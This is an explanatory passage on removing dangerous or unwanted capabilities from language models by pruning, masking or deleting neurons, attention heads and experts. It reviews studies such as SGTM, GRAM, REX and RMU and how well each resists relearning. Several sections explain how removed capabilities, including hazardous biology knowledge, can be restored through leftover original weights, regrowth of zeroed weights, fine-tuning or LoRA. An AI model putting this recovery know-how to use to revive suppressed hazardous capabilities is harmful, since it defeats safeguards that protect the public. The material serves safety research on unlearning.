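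Michaud and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2025. They trained small networks on inputs in which some bits determine the task, and the network must output whether certain other bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each network learned two unrelated families of tasks. The team then removed as many neurons as possible while keeping the first family's combined task recoverable, to see whether the second family's combined task would disappear.

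Often it did not, and a little further training restored part of it. The amount of training was too small to learn such a task from nothing, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. The outcome varied greatly with the random numbers used to initialise the network, and in some networks the second task was gone for good. It also stayed gone when Michaud and colleagues first trained the network on the task to keep, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. (Other methods place knowledge in chosen units during the original training.)

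The team then worked with Llama-3.2-1B. The aim was a smaller model that predicts Python code well, so they estimated how much the loss on Python would change without each unit and removed the units with the smallest estimates. For unit $i$, the estimate adds up each of its weights times the gradient of the loss:

$$\hat s_i = \Big|\sum_{w \in \text{unit } i} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big| .$$

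For comparison, they pruned a second model by removing the same number of units at random, then gave both models recovery training on Python. The targeted model started out better, but the random one caught up. With half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions removed, the targeted model took 5,365 training steps to match the original model's loss of about 1.3, and by then the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

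Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama has no clear division into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their score can detect. For neurons, the score's estimates correlated well with the measured effects of removal, at 0.80 on a log scale. For dimensions of the residual stream, the correlation was only 0.05, so that part of the targeted selection was probably not much better than random, which makes the result less decisive.

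### How far the findings conflict

The two teams removed opposite kinds of neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots removed those most active on code compared with other text, did no further training, and measured performance on both code and general text. Michaud and colleagues kept the units that mattered most for Python, trained the smaller model on Python, and tested it only on Python. Their result shows that Llama can relearn Python with a random half of its neurons, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model lost other skills.

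Both findings can be true. A model may rely heavily on certain neurons for code, so that removing them does immediate damage, and still have enough in its other neurons to relearn the skill quickly. The Llama result casts doubt on the suggestion that removing the selected neurons eradicates a skill.

The 2026 experiments by Siam and colleagues support this reading. They used Qwen2.5 models specialised in math or programming, recorded activations on 800 prompts from each dataset, and gave each neuron the score

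$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{target}} - \mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sigma_i + \epsilon} .$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{target}}$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on math or programming, $\mu_i^{\text{other}}$ is the same average on everyday conversations and questions about short passages, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation over all prompts. The team deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, the highest-scoring ones, or the same number at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after deleting the lowest-scoring neurons, before any recovery training.

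| Neurons deleted | 7B math | 1.5B math | 7B code | 1.5B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Performance usually fell faster once more than 15 to 20% of the neurons were gone. Random deletion was worse in all four models. Deleting the highest-scoring neurons was worst by far. The models came close to failing after losing 5% of their neurons, and at about 10% they got nothing right and many of their answers no longer made sense. Their answers to conversations and passage questions changed much less.

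So the choice of which neurons to remove matters a great deal before any further training. Siam and colleagues report recovery training only for models that had lost their lowest-scoring neurons, so it is unclear whether a model that has lost the highest-scoring 10% could relearn math just as easily.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether math can be separated from similar skills. Siam and colleagues left programming out of the comparison texts for the math models because the two skills may share underlying structures. A neuron that responds to digits or to step-by-step explanations would get a high score for math, even if it mattered just as much for programming.

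### Separating math from programming

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tested Pochinkov and Schoots' method on the harder case, removing either math or Python while keeping the other. Removing math worked, but trying to remove Python made the models produce nonsense, even when only 0.01% of the neurons were deleted (about 46 in Llama-3-8B).

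Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that math and programming share neurons. The sudden collapse of Llama-2-7B in the toxicity experiment suggests another explanation: the method may have selected a few neurons on which the whole model depends. If so, exempting those neurons from removal could be enough to separate the two skills. But if the skills share most of their neurons, no choice of neurons will separate them.

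Li and colleagues propose leaving the neurons in place and changing their values while the model runs. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, fits one normal distribution to a neuron's values on the forget set and another to those on the retain set, both taken before the nonlinear function. If a new value $v$ is more likely under the forget distribution, the method usually replaces it with

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f},$$

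where $f$ and $r$ stand for forget and retain. Suppose that a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on math. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the mean for code, so it becomes $-0.5$, one standard deviation below the mean for math. A value typical of math stays as it is, which a mask on the same neuron could not achieve.

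This method worked better than pruning for math and programming, but it still treats each neuron separately. When Li and colleagues used it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic from Llama-3-8B, performance in at least one other language also dropped significantly.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation in a layer across the forget set. If all activations for a new prompt fall within a chosen number of standard deviations of those means, the program stops and returns an error message. With both math and Python blocked, Llama-3-70B's score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K and from 61.1% to 0.5% on a Python test, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%.

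This suggests that the combined pattern of activations can identify a skill even when no single neuron belongs to it. But like a run-time mask, the method only blocks the skill and leaves all the weights in the file.

Selective removal has two requirements. A small part of the weights must produce most of the dangerous capability, and the model's internal representation of that capability must overlap little with those it needs for everything else. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) treats both as hypotheses to test on each model.

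### Low scores without lost knowledge

A model can fail a test of dangerous knowledge and still have the knowledge. Bair and colleagues looked for heads that matter for WMDP, a set of multiple-choice tests on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smallest Llama models, zeroing one head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing. Zeroing the same head also reduced the MMLU score to guessing but didn't affect three other general tests. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format. A developer who checked only WMDP might conclude that the hazardous knowledge was gone, when the model might still give it in reply to an open question.

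In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they found no such head, and no method they tried lowered the WMDP scores much. The success with math and swearing therefore may not carry over to the capabilities that developers most want to remove.

General damage can also look like selective removal. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) counts how many passages from the training data a model can recite after losing some heads. In one test, GPT-2-XL could recite 473 passages after targeted removal and only 330 after random removal. Random removal looks better by that measure, but it also severely damaged the model. In a related test, it reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%.

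### What this means for masking and deletion

Masking and deletion give the same outputs, so they leave a model with the same skills. If other units can carry out part of a dangerous task, deleting the selected units does not remove the model's ability to do that part.

Masking has a practical advantage over deletion for selective removal because specialised units are unevenly distributed across layers. Han and colleagues found that reasoning neurons were concentrated in the middle and later layers, and Siam and colleagues also found differences between layers. Deleting the same number of neurons from every layer means keeping some of the selected neurons in one layer or removing unselected ones in another.

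The two most important math heads in Llama-3.1-8B are single query heads in different layers. A mask can remove exactly those two, but deleting them would leave query-head groups of unequal size, which standard code cannot handle.

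## Can further training bring the capability back?

Removing units rarely takes a capability away for good. If the original weights are still in the model's file, anyone with the file can restore them without training. If the weights were set to zero, further training can make them grow again. Even if the units were deleted, training can teach the skill to the remaining units. Models relearn more slowly if developers concentrated the capability in a few chosen units during training and then removed those units.

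### Weights that are still in the file

*Pruning Tutorial* (Paganini, 2019) shows that saving a model masked with PyTorch's pruning module saves both the mask, as `weight_mask`, and the original weights, as `weight_orig`. If a masked neuron had incoming weights of $(1, -1)$, the file still contains those weights alongside a mask of $(0, 0)$, and anyone can restore the neuron by using the original weights without the mask.

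PyTorch's `remove` function makes the mask permanent. According to the *torch.nn.utils.prune.remove* documentation, it deletes the original matrix and the mask but does not reverse the pruning. Only their product is left, which is $(0, 0)$ for this neuron. Before releasing a file, a developer can check whether the original matrix and mask are still in it by looking for names that end in `_orig` or `_mask`.

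Even a permanent mask erases only the weights it covers. If it covers just the outgoing weights of a neuron in Muse Glimmer, 13,312 of the neuron's 19,968 weights are still in the file, and they determine how strongly the neuron responds to any text. Further training can relearn the missing outgoing weights. If an earlier version of the model is public, anyone can copy them from it.

### How zeroed weights regrow

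Take one neuron in a plain MLP, with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$, outgoing weights $v$ and activation $a_t = \varphi(w \cdot x_t + b)$ at token $t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the MLP's output at that token. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_t a_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_t (\delta_t \cdot v)\,\varphi'(w \cdot x_t + b)\,x_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_t (\delta_t \cdot v)\,\varphi'(w \cdot x_t + b) .$$

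**Only the outgoing weights are zero.** The gradients for $w$ and $b$ vanish because they contain $v$, but the gradient for $v$ does not, because the neuron still has an activation. Neuron 2 of the toy layer had an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of $(2, -1)$. If someone zeroes the outgoing weights and $\delta = (-1, 0.5)$, their gradient is $(-2, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first training step changes them from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.2, -0.1)$, a tenth of their original values. From the second step on, the incoming weights and the bias can change too. (This $\delta$ favours the neuron's old contribution. Training on other texts could give the neuron a different function.)

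**All the weights and the bias are zero.** If $\varphi(0) = 0$, then $a_t$ and $v$ are both zero and all three gradients are zero for every text, so ordinary gradient descent never restores the neuron. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also leaves them at zero. But if the bias was not set to zero, the neuron has an activation of $\varphi(b)$, and its outgoing weights usually start to grow. The same happens to a sigmoid neuron even with a bias of zero, because $\varphi(0)$ is not zero for a sigmoid.

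**If only the incoming weights and the bias are zero,** whether the neuron comes back depends on the slope of $\varphi$ at zero. GELU and SiLU have a slope of one half there, so training can change the incoming weights. ReLU has a kink at zero, where PyTorch uses a slope of 0, so a ReLU neuron keeps outputting zero.

In a gated neuron without biases, the gradient for each of the three weight vectors depends on the other two. With SwiGLU, zeroing any one vector silences the neuron, but further training can restore it. Zeroing any two also makes all three gradients zero, so training can't restore the neuron.

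The gradient for an attention head's output slice is $\sum_t \delta_t (z_t^h)^{\top}$, and the gradients that reach the query, key and value weights through the head all contain the output slice. To stop all these gradients, both the output slice and the head's result $z_t^h$ have to be zero, which requires zeroing the value weights and value bias. In grouped-query attention, the query heads in a group share those weights and biases, so zeroing them would disable the whole group. Zeros alone therefore cannot keep a single query head disabled during training if the rest of its group stays active.

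| Unit | What is zero | Can ordinary gradient descent revive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neuron | Outgoing weights | Yes |
| Plain neuron with GELU or SiLU | Incoming weights and bias | Yes |
| Plain neuron with ReLU | Incoming weights and bias | No |
| Plain neuron with $\varphi(0)=0$ | All weights and the bias | No |
| SwiGLU neuron without biases | One of its three weight vectors | Yes |
| SwiGLU neuron without biases | Any two of its three weight vectors | No |
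| Head | Output slice | Yes |
| Head with its own values | Output slice, value weights and value bias | No |
| Query head with shared values | Output slice and query weights | Yes |

These answers assume that training updates the weights directly. LoRA instead adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix, and this product can give a fully zeroed neuron new outgoing weights. If the neuron uses GELU, its incoming weights can then start to change as well. Replacing the zeros with small random numbers before training can also help revive a unit.

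### Keeping the mask on during training

Setting a weight and its gradient to zero is not always enough to keep the weight there. Many optimisers carry momentum, a running total $m$ of earlier gradients, and use it to update the weight:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m .$$

Suppose that the momentum coefficient $\beta$ is 0.9, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and the momentum $m$ is 0.5 when someone sets the weight to zero. Even if every later gradient is zero, the next step lowers $m$ to 0.45 and moves the weight to $-0.045$, and further steps move it towards $-0.45$. Once a unit's weights have left zero, its gradients may no longer vanish, and training can then change the weights further. To prevent this, the training program has to reapply the mask after every step. Adam, the usual type of optimiser for language models, also stores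 an average of past gradients and needs the same precaution.

With PyTorch's pruning module, the pruned weights stay at zero when the layer uses them, but the underlying values stored in `weight_orig` can still change. A reply in the forum thread *How training after pruning works* correctly gives weight decay as an example of what can change these values, but wrongly says that the mask does not zero their gradients. The layer multiplies the values in `weight_orig` by the mask, so the chain rule multiplies their gradients by the mask too.

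Weight decay erases the masked weights very slowly. With a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a decay setting of 0.01, common optimisers shrink each weight by a factor of $1 - 2 \times 10^{-7}$ per step. After 10,000 steps, each weight still has 99.8% of its original value. Fine-tuning with the mask on therefore does not remove the original weights from the file.

Calling `remove` before fine-tuning ends the protection, because the zeros become ordinary weights that training can update. A reply in *Finetuning a model after pruning* gives this explanation, though its author was not completely sure. In *When do we call the prune.remove() function when using the pruning toolbox*, Uzair describes what looks like this effect. Uzair pruned 70% of the channels in each layer of an image network. The network performed almost as well as the original when Uzair called `remove` before fine-tuning,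 but much worse when the mask stayed on. Uzair's code zeroes the weights that read from a channel but not all of those that produce it, so the gradients would have been nonzero from the start. The post gives no exact scores, but its result fits the derivation.

### Other units can learn the skill again

A masked unit stays silent if the mask is reapplied, and a deleted unit is gone from the model, but the remaining units can still learn. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this in three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first trained the models to find names in text, such as those of people and places. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

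DistilBERT recovered quickly. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.937 |
| Half the neurons zeroed | 0.034 |
| After two passes over the training data | 0.915 |
| After eight passes | 0.928 |

After retraining, neurons in earlier layers represented place names more strongly than before. Many of the neurons that took over the concept had already responded to words with related meanings, and they often kept their old function. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept.

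The experiment shows that a damaged model can regain a skill, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can regain one specific skill that was removed, because zeroing half of all neurons does broad damage. In DistilGPT2, zeroing a random half did more immediate harm than zeroing the neurons for place names, and the randomly pruned model recovered more slowly. Lo and colleagues also zeroed the neurons instead of deleting them, so some of the recovery could have come from those neurons regrowing, if training could update their weights. In work by Michaud and colleagues, small networks also quickly relearned part of a removed skill.

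Even a model that has never seen a subject can learn it with enough examples. A good test of removal therefore measures how much training the model needs to recover the capability, and compares that with how much a model trained without the subject needs to learn it.

### Gathering knowledge in chosen units

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this comparison for a method called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Before training starts, the developer reserves some neurons and heads in every layer for the forget set. Training then follows different rules for different texts:

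| Text | Units used in the forward pass | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Reserved units only |
| Labelled as retain | All except the reserved ones | Everything except the reserved units |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Blocking most updates from forget texts keeps their knowledge out of the other weights. Switching off the reserved units on retain texts teaches the rest of the model to work without those units. After training, the method zeroes all the reserved units' incoming and outgoing weights and the neurons' biases, but keeps the layers' output biases.

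The main experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Each layer reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons, or about 1.7% of all weights. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier labeled the articles by topic, so some articles with other labels also contained biology.

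Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles before training, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They also tested RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which starts from a normally trained model and changes its weights so that forget texts produce meaningless internal vectors. To measure relearning, they trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the normally trained model.

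| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The normal model was originally trained on roughly 137 million biology tokens. Relearning biology took about two thirds as many tokens after SGTM and a tenth as many after RMU. SGTM therefore made biology almost as hard to relearn as to learn for the first time, while RMU mostly hid the knowledge.

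SGTM's general loss was slightly higher than the filtered models', and a model that is worse at everything might also relearn slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training that had the same general loss as SGTM. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

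SGTM's general loss matched that of a normal model trained with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and environment, its loss corresponded to 38% less compute, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. SGTM therefore weakened these related subjects, but less than the strict filter, which dropped them from the training data.

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model with 965,000 Spanish tokens in its training data, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

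This works because the reserved units specialise early, so later Spanish texts change those units most, even when the texts are unlabelled. The share that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the tests measured the loss on ordinary subjects instead of performance on dangerous tasks.

### When the remaining units depend on the removed ones

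Controlling only the gradients can fail. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to remove passages that a model had memorised because they occurred many times in its training data. They first let repeated passages update one group of neurons and all other text update another. The model learned more slowly than a normal one. Removing the first group also made the model worse at predicting new text, because the other neurons had adapted to that group's presence. SGTM counters this adaptation by switching off the reserved units on retain texts.

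Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated passage its own set of neurons, called a memorization sink. A sink is active only for its passage, while the shared neurons learn from every text. Training on other passages tends to erase a passage's exact wording from the shared neurons, but not from its sink, which is switched off at the time. Memorised text therefore gradually collects in the sinks.

The team tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using children's stories as the repeated passages. Removing the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The models still predicted new text as well as normally trained models.

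A similar design worked less well for a whole subject. When Shilov and colleagues restricted only the incoming weights of the MLP and let all texts update the attention heads and outgoing weights, the model's general loss improved. But at the same general loss, it had more biology knowledge than a filtered model. Shared weights probably lose a single passage more easily than a subject that many different texts reinforce.

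### Separate modules for several capabilities

In Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the removable units are extra blocks of neurons next to the ordinary MLP. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds one block per restricted subject to every layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{total}}(x) = \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{core}}(x) + \sum_i m_i\,\mathrm{MLP}_i(x) .$$

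The developer sets each mask $m_i$ to 0 or 1, unlike in a mixture of experts, where a router chooses blocks for each token. As with single neurons, deleting a block gives the same result as masking it.

Training on a restricted subject uses the core and that subject's block. Every batch updates the block, but only some, for example half, also update the core. Updating the core more often helps the model learn the subject but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the core. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random block so that the core works with or without a block.

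Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each block had 640. They compared it with five separate models, one trained only on general text and four that each added one of the subjects. GRAM came close to these models' performance on both kept and removed subjects, with a fifth of their total training compute. Its four blocks can be switched on or off in 16 combinations.

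To test relearning, the team fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, much less training than in the SGTM test. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as data filtering did, while the model treated with MaxEnt, a post-training unlearning method, regained most of what it had lost. Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker with more data to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model.

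A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train a model on general text, freeze it, and train a separate LoRA add-on for each restricted subject. This did about as well in the main comparison, but GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once and when half the training data had no labels. The team calculated that a normal model would reach GRAM's loss on the removed subjects after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. A lower percentage means better removal.

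The team repeated the main comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the models were, the further those trained with GRAM or filtering fell behind a normal model on removed subjects. But at 2 and 5 billion parameters, the team did only one training run per method. It is also unknown whether the separation lasts through the instruction training that turns a language model into an assistant.

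### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

SGTM and GRAM have to be applied during a model's initial training. REX starts from a mixture-of-experts model that already has the dangerous knowledge. It gave nearly the same results with a router mask as with the experts deleted. Jin and colleagues tried REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

REX adds eight experts to each layer. They start as copies of the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous texts than for general ones, and REX scales down the originals so that they compete less with the copies. Of the experts, training on hazardous texts then updates only the new ones, and training on general texts updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router is trained on both kinds of text, with additional penalties that push it to send hazardous texts to the new experts and general texts to the old ones. Attention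 heads and other shared parts stay frozen.

Deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, from 83.2% to 62.9%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the knowledge was still in the old experts and the frozen parts, so Jin and colleagues applied a light version of RMU to what was left, which lowered accuracy to 32.4%. Putting the new experts back raised accuracy to 80.8%, so those experts still held most of what the model needed for the test.

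The team then trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions without the life-science parts. They tried this both without the new experts and with them attached, deleting them again afterwards. All numbers in the table are WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, new experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
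| REX, after cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, fine-tuned with new experts, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned without new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU alone, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5, although the fine-tuning data was not about biology. REX kept much more of its effect on that model, where the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. On Intern-S2, the score with REX rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, so fine-tuning undid almost half of the original reduction.

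The best REX results depend on fine-tuning with the new experts attached. The router sends biology-related text to these experts, so deleting them removes most of the updates from that text. People who download the public model don't have the experts, so the results of fine-tuning without them are a better guide to what can happen after release. Those results are 10 to 20 points higher, though still lower than RMU's. The training data left out the life sciences, so the experiment tests accidental recovery, and deliberate training on biology could restore more.

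For cybersecurity, REX was more stable. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber went from 28.2% to 27.3% for Qwen3.5 and from 26.3% to 29.8% for Intern-S2 after fine-tuning with the new experts and then deleting them.

Removing the biology knowledge also affected related subjects. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health questions make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop.

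### Two models from one training run

A developer can keep a full version of the model with its reserved units and a reduced version without them. Both versions share all other weights. This works only if the shared weights have learned to do general tasks without the reserved units, so SGTM, GRAM and REX all switch those units off on some or all of the general text.

In REX, the full version of Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP-Bio and 80.7% on MMLU after fine-tuning, while the reduced version scored 42.8% and 78.7%. GRAM can also make versions in between, because raising the multiplier on a block's output from 0 to 1 gradually restores the block's subject.

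With SGTM's standard settings, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as a normal model trained with 85% less compute, even with all units on, because biology articles could update so few weights. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology texts also update the MLP's outgoing weights and the token vectors, this gap shrank to 30%. But removal became somewhat less thorough, with a gap of 88% afterward, compared with 95% for weak filtering.

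### Hosted services and public releases

A mask can be enough on a hosted service, because users never receive the weights and so can't remove the mask. The company can store one full model and choose the mask according to what each user is allowed to do. For example, a virologist with permission could use the virology block in GRAM while other users get the same model without it. The company still has the full weights, though, so a software error or theft could expose the capability.

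If the service lets users fine-tune the model, the mask also has to stay on during training and afterwards. The remaining units can still learn the capability from the users' data, so the company has to test the fine-tuned models as well.

Users can turn off a run-time mask once a model is publicly released. To prevent this, the developer has to delete the reserved units or set all their weights and biases to zero, and keep the original matrices, old checkpoints and any separate file of removed experts out of the release.

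Once a unit's old values have been overwritten with zeros, deleting the unit adds little protection against relearning. A user can fill zeroed units with random numbers and retrain them, but can also add new neurons to a model whose units were deleted. Neither method stops a user from putting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as models trained on filtered data are, and recommend it as one layer of protection among several.
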